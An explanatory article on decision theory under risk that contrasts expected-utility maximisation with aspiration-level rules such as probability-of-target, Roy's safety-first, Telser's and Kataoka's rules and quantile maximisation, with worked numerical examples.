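# Aspiration-level decision rules and expected-utility maximisation under risk

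## Expected utility, risk attitudes and goals

Decision theory under risk concerns choices between options whose outcomes are uncertain but have known probabilities, such as bets at a roulette table. Under expected-utility theory, the prevailing theory of rational choice, a person should give every possible outcome a utility (a number for how good it is) and choose the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. A person who follows an aspiration-level rule instead sets a goal, such as "at least 1,000", and ranks the options by how likely each is to reach it. The two approaches often lead to the same choice, but they can lead to opposite choices even with the same information about the bets.

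### Lotteries, expected value and expected utility

A lottery is an option whose outcomes have known probabilities, usually written as a list of outcomes, each next to its probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), {$100, 0.5; $300, 0.3; $200, 0.2} stands for a 50% chance of $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200. The expected value is the sum of each amount multiplied by its probability, which here is $50 + $90 + $40 = $180. A player would average roughly $180 per play over a very large number of plays, though no single play pays that amount.

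Expected utility has the same form, with utilities in place of amounts. For a lottery L that pays x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, and a person with utility function u,

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

It is not obvious why anyone should rank lotteries by an average. One could look at the worst outcome instead, or at the chance of reaching some goal. The most influential defence of the average comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 started from a person's preferences between lotteries and put four conditions (axioms) on them:

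- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the first lottery is at least as good as the second, and the second at least as good as the third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Continuity: if one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of the better and the worse one is exactly as good as the one in the middle. This rules out an outcome so terrible that no probability of it, however tiny, is worth accepting.
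- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Suppose a coin lands heads and you play L₁ or L₂, whichever you chose beforehand, while on tails you get L₃ either way. Your choice should then depend only on how you compare L₁ with L₂.

By the theorem, anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks lotteries as if by expected utility, for some utility function u. The converse also holds. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are also the only differences between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

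The proof builds the utility function directly. Suppose, for example, that the best outcome is 10,000 and the worst is 0, with utilities 1 and 0. By continuity, some chance of winning 10,000, and 0 otherwise, is exactly as good to the person as 900 for sure. If that chance is 30%, the utility of 900 is 0.3. Independence lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent chance of 10,000, so every lottery reduces to one overall chance of 10,000, and the person prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

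The theorem does not determine what people should want, so someone whose goal is 1,000 can want it far more than 900 without breaking any of the axioms. To show that someone pursuing a goal is irrational by this standard, a critic has to find a pattern of choices that does break one. The theorem also leaves open whether utility is a real quantity, such as strength of desire, or only a convenient summary of preferences, and philosophers and economists still disagree about that.

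### Risk aversion as a concave curve

A person is risk-averse about money if they prefer a sure amount to any gamble with that amount as its expected value. In expected-utility theory, this preference comes from a concave utility function, whose graph rises steeply at first and then flattens as money increases. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that an extra coin is worth less to a person the more they already own, which gives the function this shape.

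In *Between Hope and Fear*, the psychologist Lola Lopes (1986) illustrates why a concave utility function implies risk aversion, using a choice between $1,000 for sure and an even chance of $2,000 or nothing. The expected values are equal, but with a concave function $1,000 has more than half the utility of $2,000, so the sure $1,000 has the higher expected utility. If utility is the square root of the amount, the sure $1,000 has a utility of 31.6, while the gamble has an expected utility of half of 44.7, or 22.4. A person with this function would trade the gamble for any sure sum above $500. Someone with a convex function, which gets steeper as money increases, has the opposite attitude and is called risk-seeking by economists.

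Economists have found the account convenient because a single curve represents both how much people value outcomes and their attitude to risk. Critics think one curve can't adequately represent both. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes two coffee drinkers who prefer one cup to a coin flip between two cups and none. One of them cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy the second as much as the first but cares a great deal about being sure of one. An expected-utility theorist has to give both the same concave function, although only the second has what we would ordinarily call an attitude to risk. Lopes similarly objects that the curve describes how people experience quantity. Another objection comes from the economist Matthew Rabin, who proved in 2000 that an expected-utility maximiser who at every level of wealth turns down an even bet to lose $100 or win $110 must also turn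 down an even bet to lose $1,000 or win any sum. Few people who would refuse the first bet would refuse the second however large the prize.

The best-known attack on expected-utility theory is a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The first is between a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million. The second is between $1 million for certain and a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people choose the chance of $5 million in the first pair and the certain $1 million in the second. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first choice requires 0.10u($5m) to be greater than 0.11u($1m). The second requires u($1m) to be greater than 0.89u($1m) + 0.10u($5m). Subtracting 0.89u($1m) from both sides leaves 0.11u($1m) greater than 0.10u($5m), which contradicts the first inequality, so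 no utility function is consistent with both choices.

These choices violate the independence axiom. Some defenders of the theory reply that the 1% outcome in the second pair is really "nothing, plus regret at having passed up a million", which differs from plain nothing and may have a lower utility. This removes the contradiction, but if theorists may redescribe outcomes whenever a choice looks inconsistent, the axioms exclude very little.

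### Stochastic dominance

A much weaker requirement than the four axioms is more widely accepted, namely that one should prefer a lottery to any other that it stochastically dominates. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every amount, it is at least as likely to pay that amount or more, and for at least one amount it is more likely to do so. For example, a 60% chance of 1,000 dominates a 50% chance of 1,000. The dominating lottery does not have to pay more in every outcome, because the comparison uses only overall probabilities. On a fair coin toss, a bet that pays 1,100 on tails dominates one that pays 1,000 on heads, even though the first bet pays nothing on heads.

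Every expected-utility maximiser who always prefers more money to less prefers the dominating lottery, whatever the curvature of their utility function. Dominance is therefore a good first test of any rival rule. But it settles few hard choices, because these are usually between a higher chance of a modest sum and a lower chance of a large one.

### Prospect theory

Prospect theory is the leading alternative to expected utility as a description of how people actually choose. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed in *Prospect Theory* that people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, such as their present position, rather than final wealth. Losses weigh more than gains of equal size (loss aversion), and people give small probabilities too much weight and moderate and large ones too little (probability weighting). Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*,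 estimated these effects in 25 graduate students, whose median loss-aversion coefficient was 2.25, meaning that a loss counted a little over twice as much as an equal gain. The median student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, well above its expected value of $5, but a 95% chance at only $78. The median student also considered a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as a sure loss of $8, and a 95% chance only as bad as a sure loss of $84. The students thus sought risk with unlikely gains and likely losses and avoided it with likely gains and unlikely losses, and 22 of the 25 showed all four parts of this pattern. The 1992 version also fixed a problem in the 1979 version, which could predict that people would choose a stochastically dominated lottery, by applying the weights to the chance of getting "this much or more" instead of to each outcome's probability separately. Loss aversion is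 now disputed. The review *Three Theories of Choice and Their Psychology of Losses* reports accumulated evidence against treating it as a fundamental regularity, and attributes part of the disagreement to researchers who confuse it with risk aversion.

### One choice, several goals

None of this yet involves a goal in the ordinary sense, a sum that a person needs or has set out to get. Consider three options:

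- A pays 900 for sure.
- B pays 1,000 with probability 0.5, and otherwise 0.
- C pays 10,000 with probability 0.1, and otherwise 0.

No option dominates another, because A is the most likely to pay at least 900, B is the most likely to pay at least 1,000, and only C can pay more than 1,000.

Someone who maximises expected value takes C, which is worth 1,000 on average, against 900 for A and 500 for B. Someone with square-root utility takes A. Suppose instead that a person must repay a debt of exactly 1,000 tonight and that 900 is no more use to them than nothing. A is certain to fall short, C succeeds one time in ten and B one time in two, so B is the sensible choice, although it has the lowest expected value. This person's aspiration level, or target, written t, is 1,000, and a result counts as a success if it is at least t.

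| Standard of choice | A | B | C | Option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 900 | 500 | 1,000 | C |
| Expected square-root utility | 30 | 15.8 | 10 | A |
| Probability of at least 800 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | A |
| Probability of at least 1,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | B |
| Probability of at least 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | C |

The choice depends on the target. With a debt of 800 the person takes A and looks cautious, but with a debt of 5,000 the same person takes C and looks risk-seeking. Any target up to 900 leads to A, any target above 900 and up to 1,000 leads to B, and any target above 1,000 and up to 10,000 leads to C. None of the options can reach a target above 10,000, so such a target gives no reason to prefer one over another. An observer who saw the choices but not the debts might well conclude that this person's taste for risk was unstable.

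The choice of B is hard to explain by the curvature of the utility function. With u(0) set at zero, an expected-utility maximiser prefers B to A only if u(900) is less than half of u(1,000). A concave function rules this out, because it gives 900 at least nine-tenths of the utility of 1,000. Preferring B to C requires u(10,000) to be less than five times u(1,000), but a convex function makes it at least ten times. So an expected-utility maximiser who is risk-averse at every level of money, or risk-seeking at every level, does not choose B. Choosing B requires a utility function that rises more between 900 and 1,000 than between 0 and 900, and then levels off. *Attitudes Toward Success and Failure* (Alaoui and Penta, 2026) describes a similar everyday case, in which a salesperson close to target gambles rather than settle just below the bonus cutoff.

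### Where the aspiration level comes from

In 1957 the psychologist Sidney Siegel used that steep stretch to define an aspiration level. Psychologists already used the term "level of aspiration", and Kurt Lewin and his students had studied how people set their own goals. Siegel wanted to infer the level from people's choices instead of asking them. According to the biography *Sidney Siegel*, he placed it at the outcome whose utility is furthest above that of the next one down. For the debtor, choosing among 0, 900, 1,000 and 10,000, that outcome is 1,000.

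Applying the definition requires only ranking the gaps between outcomes by size, which can be done with simple gambles. A student who prefers a certain B to a coin toss between an A and a C must see a bigger gap from C to B than from B to A. Siegel and his student Selwyn Becker tested the idea twice on students' aspirations for exam grades in a college course, where the students cared about the outcome.

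Business managers seem to think about risk in these terms. *Translation of Gambles and Aspiration Level Effects in Risky Choice Behavior* (Payne, Laughhunn and Crum, 1980) cites a survey of chief financial officers at Fortune 500 firms in which the most common definition of a risky investment was the probability of missing a target rate of return. That definition doesn't involve the spread of outcomes or the curvature of utility. However, only about a third of the firms replied, and survey answers are weak evidence of what managers do with money. The paper uses "aspiration level" and "reference point" interchangeably, but the two are better kept separate. In prospect theory a larger gain is still better than a smaller one and a larger loss still worse, whereas the debtor cares only which side of 1,000 the result falls on. A target can also be far above a person's present position, which is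 the usual reference point.

The economist Herbert Simon had already brought the aspiration level into the theory of choice in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), as part of his account of how people with limited information and computing power decide. In his example, a homeowner regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Simon codes the payoff as 1 for any offer of at least that amount, which is satisfactory, and 0 for any lower offer. He recognised that this gives $16,000 and $25,000 the same payoff, although any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. One of his answers was that the coding can serve as an approximation when extra money above the aspiration level adds little utility. How good the approximation is depends on the seller and on whether a $25,000 offer is actually available.

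## Rules that maximise the chance of reaching a target

Simon's homeowner sorted offers into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. If offers are uncertain, the obvious extension is to pick whatever course of action is most likely to bring in a satisfactory one. Let X be the uncertain outcome of a lottery and t the target. The probability-of-target rule is then to choose the lottery with the highest value of

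P(X ≥ t) = 1 − P(X < t).

Maximising the chance of reaching a target is the same rule as minimising the chance of falling short, because the two probabilities sum to one. Browne's *The Risks and Rewards of Minimizing Shortfall Probability* treats "probability-maximizing" as the more optimistic name for this rule.

The idea is older than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The economist Charles Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, traces it to a 1930 paper by Harald Cramér. Manski stresses that a person only has to know which outcomes are good enough and how probable they are, not how much better one outcome is than another. Economists call such a rule ordinal, because rescaling the outcomes changes no choice as long as their order is kept and the target is rescaled with them. Expected utility is not ordinal, since replacing amounts of money by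 their square roots was enough to switch the choice from a 10% chance of 10,000 to a sure 900. An ordinal rule is convenient where outcomes can be ranked but have no unit. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, gives careers and letter grades as examples. A student who wants at least a B can choose a course by the chance of getting one, without deciding how much better an A would be.

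The rule uses so little information that many lotteries tie. Suppose one lottery pays 1,000 or 0 on a coin toss and another pays 5,000 or 999. With a target of 1,000, both have a 50% chance of reaching it, although the second lottery dominates the first. The rule never ranks a dominated lottery above the one that dominates it, but it can rank them equally. Manski's remedy is to use a list of targets. A person compares the lotteries on the first target, moves to the second only if they tie, and so on. In this example, a second target of either 5,000 or 999 would break the tie in favour of the dominant lottery.

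### Coming out ahead is a different goal

The economist Paul Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, discusses a rule that sounds almost identical: of two options, take the one that will more probably leave you better off. Here each option competes with the other instead of with a fixed level t, and the result can be a circle of preferences. Some numbers make Samuelson's example concrete:

- X wins 1 with probability 0.51 and loses 10 otherwise.
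- Y changes nothing.
- Z loses 1 with probability 0.51 and wins 10 otherwise.

X beats Y 51% of the time, and Y beats Z 51% of the time. If X and Z are independent, Z beats X unless X gains 1 and Z loses 1, which happens only 26% of the time. A rule that prefers whichever option is more likely to beat the other therefore ranks X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X.

The probability-of-target rule cannot produce such a circle, because it gives each option a single number and ranks the options by it. With a target of 0, the scores are 51% for X, 100% for Y and 49% for Z. Samuelson also points out that the "better off" rule requires everyone to accept a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million. A person following the probability-of-target rule prefers that bet to declining it only if declining would miss the target.

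### Roy's safety-first rule

In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed that investors should put safety first by minimising the chance that their return falls to a disaster level d or below. This level might be the return at which a firm goes bankrupt. His rule is the probability-of-target rule with a low target. To apply it exactly, an investor needs the whole probability distribution of each option, but Roy assumed that the investor knows only each option's mean return μ and its standard deviation σ, which measures how widely returns spread around the mean.

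Chebyshev's inequality closes part of the gap. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the chance that X lies at least a distance k from its mean is at most σ²/k². Suppose the mean is above the disaster level and take k = μ − d. Every outcome at or below d is then at least k away from the mean, so

P(X ≤ d) ≤ P(|X − μ| ≥ μ − d) ≤ σ²/(μ − d)².

The investor cannot calculate the probability on the left but can minimise the bound on the right. The bound shrinks as (μ − d)/σ grows, so Roy's investor picks the option with the largest value of

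(μ − d)/σ,

the number of standard deviations between the mean and disaster. If d is the return on a riskless asset, this is the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of investment performance. Ding and Lu, in *How's the Performance of the Optimized Portfolios by Safety-First Rules*, accordingly treat Roy's portfolio and the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio as one and the same.

The Chebyshev bound is very loose. If an option's mean is two standard deviations above the disaster level, the upper bound on the chance of disaster is 25%, but the actual chance for a normal (bell-shaped) distribution is 2.3%. The looseness does no harm when all the options have distributions of the same shape, because the option whose mean is the most standard deviations above the disaster level then also has the smallest chance of disaster.

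The shortcut can fail badly when the distributions have different shapes. Suppose one asset returns 1% with probability 0.95 and 2% otherwise, and another returns 1% with probability 0.95 and 100% otherwise. The second dominates the first, and neither can lose money. Yet with d = 0 the first has a ratio of 4.8 and the second a ratio of only 0.28, because the possible 100% return greatly increases the second asset's standard deviation. An investor who chooses the higher ratio therefore takes the dominated asset, whereas ranking the assets by their exact probabilities would never favour it.

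A second limitation is that the rule requires μ to exceed d. When the mean is below the disaster level, the ratio is negative and a larger spread raises it towards zero, so the investor has a reason to seek risk. Ding and Lu prove that if investors can sell short without limit, and d is at least as high as the mean return of the least variable portfolio, then no finite portfolio is best, because for any portfolio there is some more extreme one with a higher ratio.

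### One rule, opposite choices

The choice between two assets with normally distributed returns can depend heavily on the target level. Asset 1 has a mean return of 5% and a standard deviation of 5%. Asset 2 has a mean return of 10% and a standard deviation of 20%. Because both distributions have the same shape, Roy's ratio ranks the assets exactly by their chance of reaching the target.

With a target of 0%, the mean return of asset 1 is one standard deviation above the target, and that of asset 2 is half a standard deviation above it. Their chances of reaching the target are 84% and 69%, so the investor chooses asset 1, giving up half the expected return for a better chance of avoiding a loss. With a target of 8%, the mean of asset 1 is 0.6 standard deviations below the target, and that of asset 2 is 0.1 above it. The chances are 27% and 54%, so the investor chooses asset 2, even though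 it has a 31% chance of losing money.

The switch comes at a target of 3⅓%, which each asset reaches with a probability of 63%. Asset 1 is more likely to reach any lower target, and asset 2 is more likely to reach any higher one. Manski defines risk by this pattern. One option is riskier than another if there is a single level below which it is less likely to reach any target and above which it is more likely to. Raising the target can therefore make a person switch from the less risky option to the riskier one, but never back. Unlike the usual comparison in expected-utility theory, this definition does not require the two options to have equal means.

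As with the debtor's choices, the choice of asset 2 reveals only where the target lies, in this case above 3⅓%.

### Caps and floors

Roy's rule gives no credit for a higher mean except as a distance from disaster. Lester Telser's version, from 1955, brings the mean back. The investor sets a disaster level d and a cap α on the probability of falling to it or below, discards every option that exceeds the cap, and takes the highest mean among the rest:

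maximise μ, subject to P(X ≤ d) ≤ α.

Shinji Kataoka's version, from 1963, keeps the cap but leaves the level open. The investor looks for the highest floor that the return will clear with a set probability:

maximise d, subject to P(X ≤ d) ≤ α.

For normal returns, Kataoka's floor is the mean minus a fixed number of standard deviations. If the investor wants a 95% chance of exceeding the floor, that number is 1.645, and asset 1's floor is 5% − 8.2% = −3.2%.

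| Rule and setting | Asset 1 | Asset 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of at least 0% | 84% | 69% | Asset 1 |
| Highest chance of at least 8% | 27% | 54% | Asset 2 |
| Telser: at most a 20% chance of a loss | 16%, allowed | 31%, excluded | Asset 1 |
| Telser: at most a 35% chance of a loss | Allowed, mean 5% | Allowed, mean 10% | Asset 2 |
| Kataoka: floor cleared with 95% probability | −3.2% | −22.9% | Asset 1 |
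| Kataoka: floor cleared with 60% probability | 3.7% | 4.9% | Asset 2 |

Each rule can lead to either asset, depending on its settings. When investors can mix assets freely, the three rules also recommend the same portfolio in one case, when α equals the smallest chance of disaster that any portfolio achieves. Only Roy's portfolio then satisfies Telser's cap. If the cap is looser, Telser's investor chooses a higher mean until the chance of disaster reaches α. Kataoka's investor, with the same cap, finds a floor at least as high as d and so has a chance of disaster no greater than α. This is why, in Ding and Lu's comparison, the Kataoka portfolio always has a Sharpe ratio at least as high as the Telser portfolio's.

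A cap has an awkward feature that Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, brings out. With α fixed, no increase in the mean, however large, compensates for going slightly over the cap, which conflicts with the continuity and independence axioms. Arzac's investor can choose among three undominated portfolios:

- a 35% chance of ruin and an expected final wealth of 0.89
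- a 55% chance of ruin and an expected final wealth of 0.97
- a 75% chance of ruin and an expected final wealth of 1.12

A 60% cap on the chance of ruin selects the middle portfolio. But tossing a coin to choose between the other two gives the same 55% chance of ruin and a higher expected wealth, about 1.0. Nobody who trades the chance of ruin against expected wealth at any constant rate would therefore choose the middle portfolio.

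Arzac therefore suggests replacing the cap on the probability of ruin with a penalty. The investor maximises expected wealth minus c times the probability of ruin, where c is positive. This is a form of expected-utility maximisation in which the utility function jumps at the survival level.

### Fixing the probability and maximising the level

Kataoka's rule fixes the probability of reaching a level and maximises the level, whereas the probability-of-target rule fixes the level and maximises the probability. Decision theorists study Kataoka's approach as quantile maximisation. The τ-quantile of a lottery X is the smallest level z for which P(X ≤ z) is at least τ, so the median is the 0.5-quantile. A τ-quantile maximiser ranks lotteries by their τ-quantiles. Manski believed in 1986 that nobody had proposed this model before, but for continuous returns it is equivalent to Kataoka's 1963 rule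 with τ = α.

An investor switches from asset 1 to asset 2 at a target of 3⅓%, which both assets fall short of with probability 0.37. A quantile maximiser switches at the same probability, choosing asset 1 when τ is below 0.37 and asset 2 when it is above. Raising τ therefore has the same effect as raising the target. A quantile maximiser with τ = 0 judges each lottery by its worst possible outcome (the maxmin rule), and one with τ = 1 judges it by its best (maxmax). Rostek found five axioms on preferences that characterise the whole family of rules, and showed that τ is an index of a person's tolerance for downside risk. The index does not depend on wealth or on the size of the gamble, whereas one expected-utility maximiser can be more cautious than another over small sums and less cautious over large ones.

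Like the target rule, quantile maximisation is ordinal and tends to produce ties. A τ-quantile maximiser is indifferent between a gamble and a sure payment of the gamble's τ-quantile. A median maximiser, for example, would swap asset 2 for a certain 10%, however widely its returns are spread around that figure.

Banks widely use a similar measure, Value-at-Risk, which is a quantile of losses. But Rostek notes that practitioners typically use it only to restrict which options are allowed, and then maximise the mean, which is Telser's procedure.

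An investor who fixes the probability does not have to choose a target, which is useful when the situation does not supply one. A debtor who must repay 1,000 tonight already has a target, so has little reason to start from a probability.

### Near misses and ruin

All these rules draw a line and ask how often the outcome falls on the wrong side of it. The most serious objection to the probability-of-target rule is that it takes no account of how far on the wrong side. Take a target of 1,000 and two options:

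- R pays 1,000 with probability 0.51, and otherwise costs the person 100,000, which means ruin.
- N pays 1,000 with probability 0.50, and otherwise pays 990.

The rule selects R because R has a 51% chance of reaching the target, compared with 50% for the alternative. The person accepts a 49% chance of ruin, instead of a 50% chance of falling 10 short, to gain that one percentage point.

That choice would be right if being 10 short were as bad as ruin. The debtor for whom 900 was no better than nothing is close to this position, but would presumably still mind owing another 100,000. The objection therefore limits the rule to problems in which all the failures are about equally bad.

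Roy's ratio does not help here. Both means are below 1,000, so Chebyshev's inequality gives no useful bound on the chance of falling short, and the ratio again favours R, at −0.98 against −1 for N. Lowering the target to 0 reverses the choice, because N never pays less than 990. But a person who looks only at the chance of ending below 0 is no longer trying to reach 1,000, and would be indifferent between N and a sure payment of 1. Manski's list of targets restores the goal of reaching 1,000 if it comes second, after avoiding a loss. The person then chooses N, but would also have to give up even a large chance of reaching 1,000 for a tiny reduction in the chance of a loss.

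Telser's rule with a disaster level of 0 and a cap of 5% excludes R. But it requires two numbers that were not in the original problem, and it still treats all outcomes below the disaster level alike, so a loss of 1 counts the same as a loss of 100,000. Kataoka's rule also gives the sensible answer for most settings. If the person wants a floor that holds with 60% probability, N's floor is 990 and R's is −100,000. But if R's chance of success rises from 51% to 61%, its floor becomes 1,000, and the person again risks ruin to gain an extra 10. Rostek warns against using quantile maximisation where the spread of outcomes is a concern, as it is here.

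Arzac's penalty for failure, applied to any shortfall below 1,000, shows how extreme the original choice is. The expected payoffs are −48,490 for R and 995 for N, and R is only one percentage point less likely to miss the target. Choosing R therefore makes sense only if the penalty for a miss, even by 10, is more than about 4.9 million on top of the money lost.

The most direct repair is the economist Peter Fishburn's mean-risk model of 1977, in which the size of each shortfall counts. For a lottery with outcomes xᵢ and probabilities pᵢ, the risk is

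Risk = Σ pᵢ(t − xᵢ)ᵃ, summed over the outcomes below t,

where the exponent a, which is zero or more, sets how fast the seriousness of a shortfall grows with its size. One lottery is better than another if its mean is at least as high and its risk at least as low, with a strict advantage in one of the two. With a = 0 every shortfall counts as 1, and the risk is simply the probability of missing the target. With a = 1 the risk is the average shortfall, and with a = 2 large shortfalls count much more than in proportion.

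For a = 1, R has a risk of 0.49 × 101,000 = 49,490 and N has a risk of 0.5 × 10 = 5. N also has the higher mean, so it is better on both measures. N is less risky for any exponent above about 0.002. For smaller exponents, including zero, R is less risky, but Fishburn's model leaves the two options unranked because N has the higher mean.

This repair has two drawbacks. First, it leaves some pairs unranked. Assets 1 and 2 are a typical example. With a target of 0%, asset 2 has both the higher mean and the higher risk for every exponent, so the model cannot rank them. Second, the rule is no longer ordinal, so a student cannot use it on letter grades without first deciding how much worse a D is than a C.

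The exponent a also describes an attitude to risk below the target. With a target of 0, a sure loss of 10 has the same mean as an even chance of losing 20 or nothing. The gamble has the lower risk if a is below 1 and the higher risk if a is above 1, so a person with an exponent below 1 gambles to avoid a certain miss. *Dynamic Asset Allocation and Downside-Risk Aversion* similarly distinguishes investors who mainly mind falling short at all, and are inclined to gamble, from those who mind how far short they fall.

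Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980), in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, used choices of this kind to estimate the exponent for 224 managers in North America and Europe. When the losses were ones their firms could survive, 71% were risk-seeking below the target. The researchers then told 75 of the managers that a loss of $20 million might bankrupt the company, and 64% of these switched to risk-averse choices when the options included losses of that size. The stakes were imaginary, and the target was always zero. Still, the switch is hard to reconcile with a rule that counts all failures alike. It is also a problem for Fishburn's model, because a single exponent cannot make the same manager risk-seeking over moderate shortfalls and risk-averse over ruinous ones.

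## When an aspiration rule is expected utility in disguise

The probability-of-target rule makes no use of utilities, and its preference for R over N looks like nothing an expected-utility maximiser would choose. With a fixed target, however, the rule is a special case of expected utility. Give every outcome below t a utility of 0 and every outcome of t or more a utility of 1. Then

EU(X) = 0 × P(X < t) + 1 × P(X ≥ t) = P(X ≥ t).

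A person who maximises the chance of reaching t therefore maximises the expected value of this step function, and satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Independence, the axiom that rival theories usually drop, is easy to check. Mixing two lotteries evenly with the same third lottery averages each one's chance of success with the third's, so the lottery that had the better chance still has it.

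The jump at t is compatible with the continuity axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries, not small changes in money. If three lotteries succeed with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, an even mixture of the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. Alaoui and Penta point out in *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure* (2022), the working-paper version of their 2026 article, that a utility function can satisfy the axioms without being continuous or concave. The stronger assumption that nearly identical lotteries always have nearly equal value would rule out the jump, since under the step function a sure 999.99 is worth 0 and a sure 1,000 is worth 1. Those values are accurate for a debtor whose creditor refuses partial payment, but few goals have such an exact threshold.

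The flat stretches on either side of t cause a separate problem, because they make the rule tie some lotteries with ones that dominate them. The four axioms allow these ties because none requires a person to prefer more money to less. Alaoui and Penta add that as a further condition.

### When the target is uncertain

Debtors usually know what they owe, but people with other goals often do not know exactly what it takes to reach them. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, contrast government contractors, who often have exact specifications to meet, with commercial firms, which have to guess what their customers will accept.

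Suppose, then, that the target is itself a random amount T, and that a person chooses the lottery with the highest P(X ≥ T). Let F(x) = P(T ≤ x), the cumulative distribution function of T. In plain words, F(x) is the chance that x will turn out to be enough. If the lottery pays x₁, the chance of success is F(x₁), provided that T is independent of X, so that the outcome of the lottery carries no information about the target. Weighting each of these chances by the probability of the outcome gives

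P(X ≥ T) = p₁F(x₁) + p₂F(x₂) + … + pₙF(xₙ).

This is the formula for expected utility with F in place of u. Conversely, any utility function that is bounded and never falls as money increases can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Apart from a technicality about its value at jumps, the rescaled function has every property of a cumulative distribution function, so it describes some random target T. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, proved this for von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Bordley and LiCalzi extended it to Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, in which the probabilities also come from the person's preferences.

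The lotteries A (900 for sure), B (an even chance of 1,000) and C (a 10% chance of 10,000) show how the probability of meeting an uncertain target can serve as a utility. Suppose the debtor has forgotten the size of the debt, and thinks it is 800 with probability 0.5, 1,000 with probability 0.3 and 5,000 with probability 0.2. Then 900 is enough with probability 0.5, 1,000 with probability 0.8 and 10,000 with probability 1. The overall chance of success is 0.5 with A, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 with B and 0.1 with C, so the debtor takes A. An expected-value maximiser behaves like someone who thinks the target is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10,000. A person with square-root utility behaves like someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the target is at most 900, and a 50% chance that it is at most 2,500.

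| Belief about the target T | A | B | C | Option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | B |
| 800, 1,000 or 5,000, as above | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | A |
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10,000 (expected value) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | C |
| F(x) = √(x/10,000) (square-root utility) | 0.30 | 0.158 | 0.10 | A |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction already made the utility of 900 a probability. The theorem interprets it as the probability that 900 meets a random target. It also extends the interpretation of stochastic dominance from fixed targets to random ones, since a dominating lottery is at least as likely to meet any target that is independent of both lotteries.

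Risk aversion corresponds to a concave F, which rises fastest at the bottom, so low targets are more likely than high ones. Castagnoli and LiCalzi call this pessimism and suggest that a risk-averse person believes in Murphy's law. That label fits if T is what the person would get by declining to choose. If T is a sum the person needs, a low T helps them, and Bordley and LiCalzi's word "conservative" is better. A target that most probably lies near the person's present position produces the S-shaped curve of prospect theory, concave for gains and convex for losses. Bordley and LiCalzi also argue that people are less sure of their future targets than of their present ones. In their example, the extra uncertainty flattens the curve, so the person is less cautious about gains and less inclined to gamble over losses when these lie in the future.

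None of this shows that people who maximise expected utility have a target in mind. By the theorem, no pattern of choices between lotteries could distinguish a person with utility function F from a person with an uncertain target distributed as F. Castagnoli and LiCalzi suggest that the target T could be the value of walking away, an imperfectly known threshold of ruin, or what someone in that position could fairly expect, but they admit that none of these interpretations completely convinces them. The practical case for the translation is that people may find it easier to say how likely a sum is to be enough than how much utility it has. Bordley and LiCalzi expect this to help in teaching and in business, but they report no test of it.

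### When the target depends on the outcome

The theorem requires T to be independent of the lottery, but sometimes it is not. Bordley and LiCalzi give inflation as an example. Suppose, for illustration, that inflation is equally likely to be 4% or zero, and a saver needs a return at least one percentage point above it. One fund returns 6% when inflation is 4% and 2% when inflation is zero. A second fund does the opposite. Each fund has an even chance of returning 6% or 2%, so no utility function defined on returns alone can separate them. Yet the first fund always reaches the saver's target, while the second reaches it only half the time.

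The remedy is to subtract inflation from both the returns and the target. The first fund then pays a sure 2%, the second pays −2% or 6%, and the target is a fixed 1%. Expected utility applies again, so the saver has not broken any axiom.

A rule whose target adapts to the outcome can also be equivalent to expected utility. Suppose a person starts with a target T*, independent of the lottery, and after seeing the outcome X moves the target a fraction a of the way towards X, where a is less than 1. The new target is aX + (1 − a)T*. X reaches it exactly when (1 − a)X ≥ (1 − a)T*, that is, when X ≥ T*. Adapting the target therefore does not change how the person ranks lotteries.

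### One target that does the work of a utility function

The random-target theorem turns a utility function into a whole distribution of targets. Abbas and Matheson, in *Utility–Probability Duality*, look instead for a single target that does the same work for a given lottery. They define the aspiration equivalent of a lottery X as the level x̂ at which

P(X ≥ x̂) = EU(X),

with utilities scaled from 0 to 1. If a step at x̂ replaces the person's utility function, the expected utility of this lottery stays the same. The better-known certainty equivalent is the sure sum that a person finds exactly as good as the lottery. It replaces the lottery by one number and keeps the utility function, whereas the aspiration equivalent keeps the lottery and replaces the utility function by one number.

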